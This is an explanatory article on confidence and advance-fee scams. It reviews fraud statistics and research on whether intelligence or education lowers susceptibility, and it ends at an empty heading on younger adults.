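# Why people fall for confidence scams regardless of intelligence, and what fraud research shows about susceptibility

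## What is a confidence scam, and how does advance-fee fraud work?

A confidence scam is a fraud in which the offender gains a person's trust by deception, and the person then willingly hands over money or information. That willingness separates it from burglary, card theft and most hacking. It also matters in law because, according to Associated Press' *What to know about the AP/FRONTLINE investigation into scam victims* (2026), United States financial institutions are rarely liable for payments their customers authorised, and the victim of a confidence scam has usually authorised every payment.

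The popular claim that anyone can fall for these frauds, regardless of intelligence, is hard to test as stated. "Falling for" a scam can mean several things, from answering a message to emptying a savings account, and most fraud data include no direct measure of intelligence.

### The main types

In advance-fee fraud, the victim pays a fee upfront for a larger benefit that never comes. The benefit may be an inheritance, a prize, a loan or a share of somebody else's fortune. In a romance scam, the offender feigns a romantic relationship and then asks for money. The FBI Internet Crime Complaint Center's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) uses a broader category, "confidence/romance", which also includes feigned friendships and family ties, such as a caller posing as a grandchild in trouble.

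In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer builds a romantic or friendly relationship over weeks of messages, then steers the victim towards a fake trading site that the scammers control. The FBI describes a similar pattern in what it calls cryptocurrency investment fraud. Contact begins by text message, social media, advertisement or dating app and soon moves to a messaging platform. The fake site displays profits, and the scammers offer loans so that the victim can invest more. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers demand taxes and fees first.

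That last stage is advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays to release a larger sum that does not exist. The types of scam therefore overlap, but the FBI gives each complaint a single crime type. Its count of 7,762 advance-fee complaints for 2025 leaves out 5,623 complaints about lotteries, sweepstakes and inheritances, as well as every withdrawal fee filed under investment fraud, so it understates how often scammers use the method.

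### From the Spanish Prisoner to the messaging app

The method goes back to the Spanish Prisoner letter of the late eighteenth or early nineteenth century. The writer claimed to be in touch with a rich man jailed in Spain under a false name. The recipient was asked to help pay for the man's release in return for a share of his fortune and, in some versions, marriage to his daughter. Once the recipient had paid, the writer reported new difficulties that required more money. Eugène François Vidocq, a French criminal turned detective, described the trick in his memoirs, and in March 1898 the New York Times warned of its return under a headline that called it an old swindle.

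A version of advance-fee fraud with a Nigerian setting became common in the 1980s, first by post and then by fax. In one typical letter, the sender posed as a director of the state oil company with $20 million of unspent budget to move abroad, and offered the recipient 30 percent for the use of a bank account. These are called "419" letters, after the section of the Nigerian Criminal Code that deals with fraud. Despite the name, people in many countries send them, and some only pretend to be Nigerian.

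Email then made each letter almost free to send. Messaging apps and social media let a scammer write to the same person every day for weeks and bring up money only after a friendship or romance seemed to exist.

### One advance-fee fraud, step by step

The fraud begins with an unexpected message. The sender poses as an official, lawyer, banker or bereaved relative and describes a large sum of money that they cannot access alone. They offer the recipient a share, often between ten and fifty percent, for helping to move it.

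If the recipient replies, the scammer tries to make the story convincing by sending forged documents with stamps and seals. The scammer may also write as other characters, perhaps a bank clerk or a second official. At about this point the scammer may ask for bank details. Scammers seldom use these to take money directly, because a bank can trace and reverse an unauthorised withdrawal. The request shows the scammer how far the target will go and gets the target used to complying.

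The scammer then says that the target must pay a tax, bribe or transfer charge, or hold a minimum balance, before the money can be released. The fee is small compared with the promised sum. The target sends it by a method that is hard to reverse, such as a wire transfer or cryptocurrency.

After the first fee, the scammer invents a reason for a second, and then a third. By then the victim would get the earlier payments back only if the deal went through, which is one of several pressures that scammers exploit. If the story involves bribery or stolen funds, the victim also has a reason not to tell a friend or bank clerk who might recognise the scam. The requests continue until the victim runs out of money, grows suspicious or hears the truth from a third party, and the scammer then disappears. The FBI also warns of recovery scams, in which somebody offers to get the lost money back for another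 fee, so victims can be defrauded again even after they know about the first fraud.

Each step in this sequence is a message or a transfer, and the fraud continues only if the victim acts each time. The scammer and the victim never need to meet or speak. Scammers use whatever channel works. The AP-NORC Center (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, asked 341 people who had lost money or personal information to a scam how it had reached them, and let them choose more than one answer. Phone calls were the most common answer at 39 percent, followed closely by email (38 percent), text messages (36 percent) and social media (35 percent).

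### Three factors in the risk of loss

Because the fraud needs an approach, a response and a payment, the probability that a person loses money splits into three factors:

P(loss) = P(exposed) × P(engages, given exposure) × P(pays, given engagement)

A person is exposed when a scammer approaches them, engages when they respond, and complies when they hand over money or information. The probability that a person complies is the probability of being exposed, times the probability of engaging once exposed, times the probability of complying once engaged. This is exact as long as nobody engages without being exposed or complies without engaging. Susceptibility is the probability of complying once exposed, which is the product of the last two factors. Many studies estimate it from questionnaires, without observing what people do when a scam reaches them.

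Studies that measure different factors can reach opposite findings about the same people. The figures below are invented to show how.

| | Exposed | Engages, if exposed | Pays, if engaged | Loses money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 2% | 25% | 0.45% |
| Group B | 50% | 6% | 20% | 0.60% |

Researchers can correctly name different groups as the one at risk, depending on what they measure. Those who count incoming scam messages will name Group A, as will those who interview people who have already replied, since Group A's members pay more often once they engage. Researchers who send both groups a harmless imitation scam and count replies, or who survey losses in the whole population, will name Group B.

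Real data on age show the same pattern. Adults 60 and over are more likely than younger adults to encounter scam attempts every day, according to AP-NORC Center's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026). Yet the Pew Research Center found that younger Americans were slightly more likely to have ever lost money to an online scam or attack, as 21 percent of all adults had. Losses reported to the FBI were larger among older people. Those 60 and over reported $7.7 billion in losses for 2025, about $38,500 per complaint, compared with roughly $5,000 per complaint for people in their twenties. These figures also depend on how much a person loses once they pay, which the equation leaves out, and older people often have more savings to lose.

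The Associated Press supports its statement that "virtually nobody is immune to scams" partly with the finding that 98 percent of Americans suspect scammers have targeted them. That figure concerns only the first factor, being targeted, and would be just as high if almost everyone deleted the messages.

### How much people lose, and how much goes unreported

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is one of two federal agencies that publish the main American fraud counts. In its testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC said consumers filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with reported losses of $15.9 billion. In 2024, they filed 2.6 million reports, with losses of just over $12 billion. The FTC attributes the rise largely to more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more.

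The FBI recorded 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses for 2025, with losses up 26 percent from 2024. The total includes crimes such as data breaches and ransomware; the FBI classes $17.7 billion of it as cyber-enabled fraud. Investment fraud accounts for $8.6 billion, confidence/romance fraud for $929 million and advance-fee fraud, narrowly defined, for $156 million. Adding the FBI's total to the FTC's would count some reports twice, because the FBI's complaint centre contributes reports to the FTC's database.

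According to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), the same FBI report is the first in the series' nearly 25-year history to include a section on artificial intelligence. It lists 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of all losses. Confidence/romance cases account for only $19 million of that. The FBI applies the label when a complaint refers to AI, so the count depends on what victims noticed, and the bureau says many do not realise how far AI may be involved. Someone who has only exchanged written messages has little chance of telling whether software wrote them. The count could also include scams that did not use AI, such as one where the scammer merely advertised a worthless trading product as AI.

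Polls reach people who never file a complaint. The AP-NORC Center surveyed 1,133 adults in February 2026. Only 2 percent said they never receive messages, calls or advertisements they suspect are scams, while 58 percent said they receive them daily. Seventeen percent had at some point lost money to a scam, and 24 percent had given away personal information. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) notes that about three in ten adults had done at least one of the two. These answers cover a lifetime and every kind of scam. For a single year, WICPA's *Americans lost $68B to scams in 2025, study finds* (2026) reports on a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which estimated that 15 million adults, 6 percent of the population, fell victim to financial scams in 2025.

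Most of these people never appear in the federal figures. In the AP-NORC poll, 58 percent of victims had told their bank or card company, but only 15 percent had told federal law enforcement. The FTC cites earlier research that found 4.8 percent of mass-market fraud victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that takes consumer complaints. Many victims in the Gallup survey doubted they would recover their money or did not know where to report the crime, according to ConsumerAffairs. Others don't report it because they are ashamed, and some because they still believe the scammer.

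The size of unreported losses is uncertain. The FTC says that the cost of fraud in 2024 "could be as high as" $195.9 billion after allowing for underreporting, and news stories tend to repeat this upper figure as if it were the agency's best estimate. For older adults alone, the FTC (2025) published estimates for the same year that differ eightfold depending on the method, from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, estimates losses of $148.2 billion for 2025 by scaling up the FBI's data. The estimate for that year from the Gallup survey, which asked people directly, is about $68 billion, still more than four times what consumers reported to the FTC.

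Underreporting also distorts the picture of who the victims are, because people who report a scam may differ from people who do not. Half of the AP-NORC respondents who had lost money said they got some or all of it back. The Associated Press and the television programme FRONTLINE interviewed 58 victims, who had lost from several thousand dollars to $4 million, and only one of them recovered any money.

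### Measuring cognitive ability

Psychologists measure cognitive ability with a battery of tests. In a reasoning test, people work out the next figure in a pattern or the next number in a series, and in a memory test they may recall a list of words after a delay. Speed tests count how many simple symbol matches a person completes in a minute or two. Knowledge tests often rely on vocabulary. People who do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the rest, so researchers can combine the scores into one general measure. But speed and reasoning about unfamiliar problems decline over adulthood, while vocabulary holds up much longer, so two studies of older people can both report on "cognitive ability" and measure rather different things.

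Fraud complaints do not record intelligence test scores, so researchers often use a stand-in, usually education. Education correlates with ability, but it also reflects family income and year of birth, since many able people who are now in their eighties left school early. It also affects a person's job, savings and time online, all of which can change their exposure to fraud. In the Gallup survey, victimisation was higher among adults without a bachelor's degree and also among those with lower incomes, so the gap by degree alone cannot separate the effect of reasoning ability from that of income.

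Researchers measure financial literacy with a short quiz on topics such as compound interest, inflation and spreading risk. A clever person who has never invested may do badly on it, and the knowledge it tests has no obvious use in judging whether an online romantic partner is real. The absence of dementia is an even cruder measure of intelligence, because a diagnosis or screening test uses a cut-off near the bottom of the range and groups together everyone above it, from the slightly forgetful to the brilliant. Comparing people with and without dementia can show that severe impairment raises risk, but not whether a very able person is safer than an average one.

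Journalists often use occupation in the same way. The Associated Press interviewed victims who included IT professionals and academics. Their cases show that such people can lose money to scams. To learn how often they do, a researcher would also need to know how many IT professionals and academics encountered similar scams and paid nothing.

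## Who loses money to advance-fee and romance scams?

Complaint files miss most victims, so researchers need another way to find victims to compare with other people. For the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Risk factors for advance fee fraud victimisation*, police used records from AUSTRAC, the national financial intelligence agency, to list people in the state of Victoria who had sent money to Nigeria through a transfer service between April 2007 and March 2008. This method could reach victims who had never reported anything, and about 20 percent of survey respondents had told nobody what had happened.

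### Payments from Victoria to Nigeria

In September 2008, Victoria Police sent a questionnaire to 1,410 people on the list, and 202 replied. The researchers counted a respondent as a victim if the answers met at least two of six criteria:

- The person had sent money to someone outside the family and outside normal business.
- The recipient had asked for money repeatedly before the person paid.
- The person had paid in response to a contact from a stranger.
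- The story matched a known advance-fee method, such as lottery winnings or a foreign dignitary in need of help.
- The person had recovered no money and received nothing in return.
- Somebody had threatened or intimidated the person over the payment.

By these criteria, 120 respondents were victims. Most of the other 82 had sent money to family or friends or donated to organisations in Nigeria. Read literally, the first and fifth criteria would also count a donor to a genuine Nigerian charity as a victim, so the researchers presumably used some judgement.

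| Type of scam | Victims | Approximate loss (A$) | Age group most associated with it | Income most associated with it (A$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating or relationship | 42 | 17,500 | 45–54 | 20,000–40,000 |
| Lottery and other advance-fee | 46 | 11,500 | 65 and over | Under 20,000 |
| Online purchase, job or charity | 32 | 1,000–4,000 | 18–24 | Under 20,000 |

Among victims who gave a figure, total losses ranged from A$100 to A$120,000 and averaged around A$12,000. About three-quarters had paid more than once, and over 40 percent had paid five times or more. Most used their savings, but 13 percent took out a personal loan and 5 percent mortgaged property. Respondents aged 35 to 44, and those earning more than A$40,000 a year, were more likely to be non-victims.

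The researchers reported little variation in victims' education across the three types of scam. That result compares victims only with other victims, and it would hold whether nearly all the victims in each group had university degrees or nearly all had left school early. It therefore cannot show whether victims are about as educated as the general population, or whether education lowers the risk.

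The response rate of 14.3 percent also limits the other findings. The share of people on the list who were victims could be anywhere from 9 percent, if none of the 1,208 people who ignored the questionnaire were victims, to 94 percent, if all of them were. The questionnaire came from the police and included advice about fraud, which may have made people who already had suspicions more likely to reply, and those who were ashamed or still believed the story less likely. Nobody knows whether better-educated victims were more or less likely to reply.

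The comparison group is also unusual, because everyone in it had sent money to Nigeria for some other reason. Many presumably had relatives there, and people need an income to support relatives abroad. The non-victims' higher incomes may therefore reflect who sends money home more than who resists fraud.

The institute later repeated the research with a larger sample. Emami, Smith and Jorna (2019), in *Online fraud victimisation in Australia*, surveyed 203 victims who had reported losses of at least A$300 to Scamwatch, the consumer regulator's website. They compared them with 321 members of a market-research panel who had sent money overseas and were satisfied with the result. For the main analysis, they paired 176 victims with 176 non-victims of the same age, gender and level of education. Because the paired groups were equally educated by design, education could not distort the other comparisons,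 but the study also cannot test whether education matters.

It did find that victims and non-victims checked offers differently. Victims were more likely to have done some research before sending money, but they relied on the business's own website, while non-victims looked for independent reviews. In the earlier survey, 30 percent of victims had looked into the scammers' identity, and around 40 percent had received forged proof of it, such as passport details or bank records. Many of these victims had tried to be careful, but the evidence they used to check the story came from the scammer.

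### Romance scam victims in Britain

The best-known evidence that educated people are at risk concerns romance scams. *Do You Love Me?* (Whitty, 2018) compared 200 romance scam victims with 10,723 people who said they had never fallen for any mass-marketing fraud (a scam sent to large numbers of people). All lived in the United Kingdom and belonged to a paid online survey panel. They gave their age, gender and education, and rated their own knowledge of cybersecurity. They also answered personality questionnaires on impulsivity, trust, trustworthiness, kindness, greed, addictive tendencies and how far they felt in control of events, but none of these measures tested cognitive ability.

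Of the victims, 63 percent were aged 35 to 54, 21 percent were younger and 16 percent were older. Whitty had predicted that less educated people would be more likely to be victims, but found that they were less likely. Victims also scored higher on two kinds of impulsivity, urgency (a tendency to act rashly under strong emotion) and sensation seeking. They scored higher on addictive tendencies and lower on kindness. Whitty describes victims as "more trustworthy" in the paper's abstract, but the results show a difference in how much they trusted other people and no significant difference in trustworthiness.

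The abstract also describes the typical victim as a woman. Women made up 60 percent of the victims, but Whitty reports in *Predicting susceptibility to cyber-fraud victimhood* that they made up 63 percent of the same panel, so they were not over-represented in the raw figures. The gender difference appeared only when the statistical model controlled for the other characteristics.

The model as a whole had a Nagelkerke R² of 0.354, on a scale from 0, for a model that predicts no better than the average rate, to 1, for perfect prediction. It therefore did noticeably better than guessing, but the figure covers age, gender and education as well as personality, so it doesn't show how strong any single trait is. Romance scam victims were only 1.8 percent of the people in the comparison. A trait that doubled somebody's odds would raise their risk from about 1.8 percent to 3.6 percent, and the great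 majority of people with that trait would still not be victims.

The finding on education has several possible explanations. Whitty suggests that educated people may use dating sites more or be too confident that they can spot a scam, but she did not test either idea. The educated panel members may also have met more romance scammers, since everyone on the panel had come across some kind of online scam but not necessarily a romance scam. The personality results are harder to interpret because victims answered the questions after the fraud. The kindness questions covered things like helping a neighbour in the past month, so a scammer who cut a victim off from friends could have lowered that score.

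Comparing victims with other people who use dating sites can reduce the problem of exposure. Buchanan and Whitty (2013), in *The online dating romance scam*, surveyed 853 people through a dating company and 397 through a support site for victims. Victims did not differ from the rest in loneliness, extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism or sensation seeking. They differed only in their romantic beliefs, particularly idealisation, the belief that a true love will be a nearly perfect partner.

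Even that difference was small. Converted from the related measure that the researchers reported, the models' scores on the scale used above are roughly 0.05 and 0.14 in the two samples. Sensation seeking may have mattered in the later study partly because sensation seekers are more likely to try online dating, where the scammers operate. The two studies also differed in what they counted, since most of the people in the dating-company sample who had been fooled had not lost any money. Buchanan and Whitty did not include education in these models, so the results neither support nor contradict the later finding that victims were well educated.

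### Highly educated victims

The Associated Press and FRONTLINE interviewed 58 victims aged 32 to 90, including IT professionals, academics and people struggling to make ends meet. One of them, Chris Colocousis, a divorced man in his sixties from Massachusetts, lost about $400,000 in retirement savings. A woman calling herself Eliza had contacted him on Facebook and said she worked for a well-known financial firm, according to WTOP News' *Two victims on opposite sides of the global scam industry* (2026). Seeing her on a video call convinced him that she was real. He described himself as "an educated guy" and said his flaw was wanting companionship.

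Jane Isay, a former book editor, was 81 and living independently when a message appeared on her computer with instructions to ring a number about her bank account. The man who answered said that thieves were about to take $35,000 and that she must withdraw the money first. She went to two branches, because the first did not have enough cash, and kept her phone on so he could direct her. At the second branch, the head teller warned her in a note that it was a scam. "I think of myself as a pretty smart person," Isay told Knowable Magazine. In the same article, Duke Han, a neuropsychologist at the University of Southern California, says that his research on older scam victims includes many participants with no cognitive impairment, among them doctors and lawyers.

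Such cases prove that highly educated people can lose money to scams, but even a much longer list would not show how often they do. In a small American survey, *Scammed by Love*, Cole (2024) questioned 31 people who had lost money in romance scams, an average of $133,647 each. Of these, 22 had a college degree, or 2.4 for each victim without one. This doesn't show whether graduates were more likely than others to lose money, because that depends on how many of the people scammers approached had degrees. If half did, graduates were 2.4 times as likely as others to lose money. If four-fifths did, graduates outnumbered others four to one and were about 40 percent less likely to lose money.

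Recruitment may also overrepresent educated victims. Cole found participants through community partners and social media, and people with degrees may be more willing to fill in an academic survey. Press interviews depend on who agrees to speak to a reporter, and a professor who loses everything to a romance scam is more newsworthy than one who ignores the message.

### Repeat victims

A "repeat victim" can be someone who pays several times in one scam or someone who falls for several separate scams. Most of the Victorian victims were repeat victims in the first sense, as one would expect from a fraud built on one fee after another. Emami and colleagues identified 58 repeat victims and 103 one-time victims by checking whether each person's total payments overseas exceeded their largest single payment. This method cannot distinguish several fees in one fraud from several frauds, and an ordinary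 transfer to a relative could also have raised the total. Subject to those limits, the repeat victims were more likely to have had a relationship breakdown in the previous five years and to have sent money to people they did not know.

Whitty's British panel gives a better count of people who fell for separate frauds. Of its 1,057 victims of online fraud, 329 (31 percent) had fallen for more than one. If everyone on the panel had faced the same risk, and one fraud had no effect on the chance of another, only about 5 percent of victims would have done so, which makes bad luck alone a poor explanation. Some people may be more susceptible throughout their lives, some may encounter more scams, and scammers may return to people who have already paid. Whitty found little difference between one-time and repeat victims in personality, background or online habits. This somewhat favours the last explanation,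 although the questionnaires may have missed the characteristic that matters.

Other British figures are lower, partly because they cover different periods. Whitty cites official statistics in which 16 percent of fraud victims were defrauded again within the same twelve months. In her own earlier survey of 2,000 adults, 26 percent of online fraud victims had fallen for more than one scam in their lives. Age also seems to matter. Benjamin Havers and colleagues at University College London analyzed more than 35,000 survey responses, as reported in Powers Health's *Who is at risk for cybercrime* (2024). They found that people aged 75 and over were less likely than younger people to experience cybercrime, but twice as likely to be repeat victims and more than four times as likely to lose money. Cybercrime includes more than confidence scams, so the ratios for scams alone could differ.

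### Why people keep paying

Many victims have known the scammer for a while before they send money. In the Victorian survey, over half had been in contact more than five times before they first paid, and one in six had been in contact at least 20 times. Three-quarters had not discussed it with anyone before paying, so nobody else had a chance to object. Nearly 30 percent were still in contact with the scammer when they filled in the questionnaire. Some had not reported the fraud because they still hoped to recover their money, a hope most common among victims of lottery and similar scams.

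Other scammers can exploit a victim's hope of recovering the money. FRONTLINE's *Most Scam Victims Get No Help and Some End Up Losing More* (2026) describes Simon, a widower who went online for company after his wife of 43 years died. Over a few months, a scammer posing as a woman called Emily took $800,000 from him. He still had to repay $185,000 he had borrowed, and he owed tens of thousands of dollars in extra tax on his withdrawals. Then another scammer offered, for a fee, to put him in touch with the Secret Service to recover his losses.

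In a romance scam, the victim also stands to lose the relationship. Buchanan and Whitty report that victims often find it very hard to accept that the relationship was never real, even after the police have told them. Scammers use this to start what the researchers call a second wave of the fraud. The scammer admits to lying at first but claims to have since fallen in love with the victim. This confession explains away the evidence against the scammer, who can then keep asking for money.

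Whitty has also compared romance scams to gambling, suggesting that each stage feels like a near win that draws the victim back in. The victims' higher scores on addictive tendencies fit that idea but support it only weakly, because the questionnaire measured a general disposition after the scam, not what kept people paying at the time.

Some people send money even when they doubt the scammer's story. FRONTLINE's *Inside the World of Scams* (2026) describes a woman who fell in love with a man called Donnie. Everyone in her life had warned her for months, and she knew at the back of her mind that he did not exist. She also knew that she would send the money anyway, so better evidence that Donnie was fake might not have stopped her.

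## Does intelligence protect people from fraud?

Education is a rough stand-in for intelligence, so better evidence comes from researchers who tested both people's cognitive ability and their responses to scams. Most of this research concerns older adults. It suggests that low or declining ability raises the risk only moderately, and that many people with good scores are still susceptible.

### Cognition and susceptibility in old age

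Much of the evidence comes from the Rush Memory and Aging Project, whose researchers have followed older people in the Chicago area since 1997 and test their cognition every year. In *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons*, Boyle, Yu and colleagues (2012) studied 420 participants without dementia, whose average age was 83.5. They combined the results of 19 tests of memory, language, speed and reasoning into a single score for each person. To measure susceptibility, they asked participants to rate their agreement with five statements from 1 to 7, including a warning about things that sound too good to be true and a statement about feeling obliged to answer the phone even to an unknown caller.

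People with higher cognitive scores tended to give answers that indicated less susceptibility. The correlation was −0.30, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. The correlation for years of education was −0.13, so using education as a stand-in for ability would have understated the link by more than half.

Boyle and colleagues also used earlier tests, covering an average of 5.5 years, to calculate how quickly each person's scores had fallen. People with faster decline were more susceptible, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and starting score. Declining one standard deviation faster was associated with about as much extra susceptibility as being five years older. The result held after they excluded 86 people with mild cognitive impairment (memory or thinking problems that fall short of dementia). Starting score was more weakly related to susceptibility,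 and that relationship narrowly missed statistical significance. On these estimates, a person whose scores have fallen to a certain level is more susceptible than someone who has always scored at that level.

Lifelong intelligence may still matter. Participants were already old when they took their first cognitive test, and some had probably declined by then. They answered the scam questionnaire only once, so researchers couldn't observe whether their susceptibility rose as their cognition fell.

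In *The Causes and Consequences of Financial Fraud Among Older Americans*, Gamble, Boyle and colleagues (2014) found that decreasing cognition predicted both actual fraud victimisation and higher susceptibility scores. Victims also tended to be overconfident about their financial knowledge. Gamble and colleagues studied the same Rush participants, so their result extends the earlier finding to a new outcome but doesn't confirm it in a new group.

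In *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* (2017), Judges, Gallant and colleagues surveyed 151 people over 60 in southern Ontario, 51 of whom said they had been victims of fraud. Participants rated their own language, memory and attention instead of taking tests. Victims rated themselves 0.65 standard deviations lower than non-victims on average. If both groups' ratings are normally distributed with the same spread, about a quarter of the victims rated themselves above the average non-victim. Victims and non-victims had similar levels of education, although nearly a third of participants did not state theirs.

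Judges and colleagues write that a 10-point drop in the rating, which runs from 24 to 120, makes a person about 11 times more likely to be a victim. This appears to be a mistake. Their model has an odds ratio of 0.93 per point, so a 10-point drop roughly doubles the odds (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48). Even that increase may partly reflect hindsight, since people who have lost money to a scam may judge their own memory more harshly.

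In Japan, *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* (Ueno, Daiku and colleagues, 2021) compared 50 older people with cognitive decline, some of whom had mild dementia, with 51 without cognitive decline. Despite the paper's title, the two groups had almost the same average score on a questionnaire about vulnerability to scams (4.92 and 4.62, p = 0.56). Among the people with decline, those with better cognition gave answers indicating greater vulnerability, the opposite of the Chicago result.

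Ueno and colleagues suggest that people with more severe decline may not understand a scammer's offer well enough to act on it. Another possibility is that they are less aware of their own weaknesses, and so say on a questionnaire that tempting offers don't interest them. The researchers also screened 20 possible predictors in only 50 people, which tends to exaggerate the strength of any predictors found.

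In *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, Shang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reviewed 21 studies. They report that more than 60 percent of the research on susceptibility attributes it to cognitive decline, but find no consensus on how decline makes people susceptible. Counting conclusions gives a small study as much weight as a large one. Several of the papers also come from the Rush team, so they are not independent of one another.

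### What a correlation of −0.30 means

A correlation is easier to judge when converted into a share of people. Suppose that cognition and susceptibility both follow a normal distribution, with each measured in standard deviations from its average. If the correlation between them is r, a person with susceptibility s has this probability of scoring above the median in cognition:

P(above median) = Φ(r × s ÷ √(1 − r²))

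Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. The most susceptible tenth of people have s above 1.28, and their average is about 1.75. For r = −0.30, the formula gives Φ(−0.55), so about 29 percent of this group would score above the median in cognition, compared with 50 percent if the traits were unrelated.

The table gives the same calculation for other correlations, along with the chances that people above and below the median are in the most susceptible tenth.

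| Correlation | Share of the most susceptible tenth who score above the median | Chance of being in that tenth, if above the median | Chance of being in that tenth, if below the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| −0.13 | 41% | 8% | 12% |
| −0.30 | 29% | 6% | 14% |
| −0.38 | 24% | 5% | 15% |

With a correlation of −0.30 between cognitive ability and susceptibility to fraud, people below the median in cognitive ability are about 2.4 times as likely as people above it to be in the most susceptible tenth. But cognitive ability accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in susceptibility (the square of 0.30). The rest comes from other traits, circumstances and measurement error.

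The true correlation could be stronger than −0.30, because answers to the five statements were only moderately consistent with one another (0.63, where 1 is perfect), and inconsistent answers make a correlation look weaker than it is. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of 0.63, which gives the −0.38 in the last row. The true correlation could also be weaker, because −0.30 includes the effect of age. The oldest participants were more susceptible, and cognition generally falls with age.

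### A simulated scam in Chicago

To find out what people actually do, researchers at Rush and the investor education foundation of FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, ran a simulated scam. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment. Between October and December 2021, the researchers contacted 644 participants in the Rush project, posing as an invented government agency called the US Retirement Protection Task Force. An ethics board approved the deception. The participants had not agreed to this particular experiment, and the researchers planned to explain it to them afterwards.

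The 644 participants had an average age of 85.6 and an average of 16 years of education, and 82 had dementia. Each was due to receive two letters about a possible breach of an account connected to their Social Security and Medicare benefits. The letters asked them to confirm their details by calling a free number or visiting a website. The researchers sent the same information to the 223 people with valid email addresses, and a live agent tried to phone every participant twice.

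The agent's calls were answered by 186 people, and another 17 rang the number themselves. The researchers classed people as sceptical if they gave away no personal information and either questioned the agent, asked what the agency was or refused to cooperate. Everyone else who spoke to the agent went into a "conversion" group. They raised no doubts, confirmed details such as their name or address, or gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

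| | Did not engage | Engaged with scepticism | Engaged without scepticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 441 | 97 | 106 |
| Share of all participants | 68.5% | 15.1% | 16.4% |
| Average cognitive score | −0.05 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Share with dementia | 14.3% | 4.1% | 14.2% |
| Financial literacy (correct answers) | 74.7% | 80.0% | 72.8% |
| Scam awareness (1 to 7, higher is less aware) | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.55 |
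| Years of education | 16.0 | 15.7 | 16.4 |

Nearly three-quarters of the people who engaged without scepticism gave personal information, or about 12 percent of all participants. Almost 5 percent of participants gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. People who rang the number themselves seemed more vulnerable than people who answered a call. Twelve of the 17 who rang engaged without scepticism, compared with about half of those who answered.

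The sceptics had the highest average cognitive score, but the only difference in cognition that Yu and colleagues report between two specific groups is between the sceptics and the people who never engaged. The unsceptical group scored slightly higher than the non-engagers. The sceptics scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than the unsceptical group, who had also spoken to the agent, so the two groups' scores overlapped a great deal. The unsceptical group had spent slightly longer in education than the sceptics, although the differences in education could be due to chance.

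The groups differed more clearly in knowledge. Sceptics scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the financial literacy questions than the unsceptical group, which was also less aware of scams than either of the others. When Yu and colleagues excluded everyone with dementia, the sceptics still had the highest average cognition and financial literacy, but these differences were no longer statistically significant, while the difference in scam awareness remained. With fewer people to compare, a modest effect of cognition could easily have gone undetected.

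It is hard to know why 441 participants (68.5 percent) did not engage. Some may have recognised the letters as fraudulent, and others may have been out when the phone rang. The researchers recorded 246 visits to the fake website but could identify only 20 of the participants behind them, so some people classed as not engaging may have visited it. Nobody knows how the 441 would have responded to the agent. Among the 203 who talked to the agent, 52 percent engaged without scepticism.

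The experiment also differed from a real scam. Nobody lost money, and a person could enter the unsceptical group just by telling the agent that they had not changed their address, which is a much smaller step than paying a fee. The agent did not use high-pressure tactics, and the agency did not exist. Yu and colleagues therefore expect real scammers to succeed more often. The participants were mostly white and well educated. They also dealt with the agent by phone, so the results may not apply to scams conducted entirely in writing.

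### National surveys

Larger surveys give less support to the idea that cognition protects people. In *Exploring the Risks and Consequences of Elder Fraud Victimization*, DeLiema, Deevy and colleagues (2018) analysed data on 11,461 people from the Health and Retirement Study, which follows a nationally representative sample of Americans over 50. These people had filled in a questionnaire in 2008, 2010 or 2012 that asked whether they had been victims of fraud in the past five years. The analysis used each person's cognitive scores from six years before the questionnaire, so the fraud could not have affected the scores.

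In the study by DeLiema and colleagues, about 5 percent of people reported fraud, and those with lower cognitive scores were no more likely to do so. No factor reliably predicted fraud in all three years. When the researchers combined the years, people who were younger, male, better educated or more depressed reported fraud more often. Each additional year of education had a coefficient of 0.004. If this is a change in probability, as its size suggests, four more years of education would correspond to a rate of reported fraud about 1.6 percentage points higher. When each year was analyzed separately, education was a significant predictor in only one, so this is weak evidence that education increases the risk.

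DeLiema and colleagues also tried to sort the victims into types. The largest type, 40 percent of victims, consisted mainly of white married couples without a college education. Another 24 percent were mostly older, wealthier white couples who had been to college. The types overlapped a good deal, and the researchers concluded that anyone may become a victim "under the right circumstances and incentives". In *Financial Fraud among Older Americans* (2018), they again found few consistent risk factors.

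Dutch researchers reached a similar conclusion with a sample that included younger adults. In *Risk factors for fraud victimization*, Koning and colleagues (2023) examined demographic background, personality, mental and cognitive health, online activities and knowledge of fraud. They found no clear profile of the people most at risk, except that those people tended to have low self-control, come from a non-Western immigrant background or use the internet often. Better knowledge of fraud seemed to reduce susceptibility. The survey covered 2,864 people and twelve categories of fraud, according to the University of Twente's *One in six Dutch citizens falls victim to fraudsters*. According to Koning's doctoral thesis, *Fraud studies into victimization and prevention*, 16 percent of people aged 16 and over experienced fraud in 2020.

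The Dutch result makes a large effect of cognitive health unlikely, but cognitive health is only a crude measure of intelligence.

### Younger adults and social intelligence

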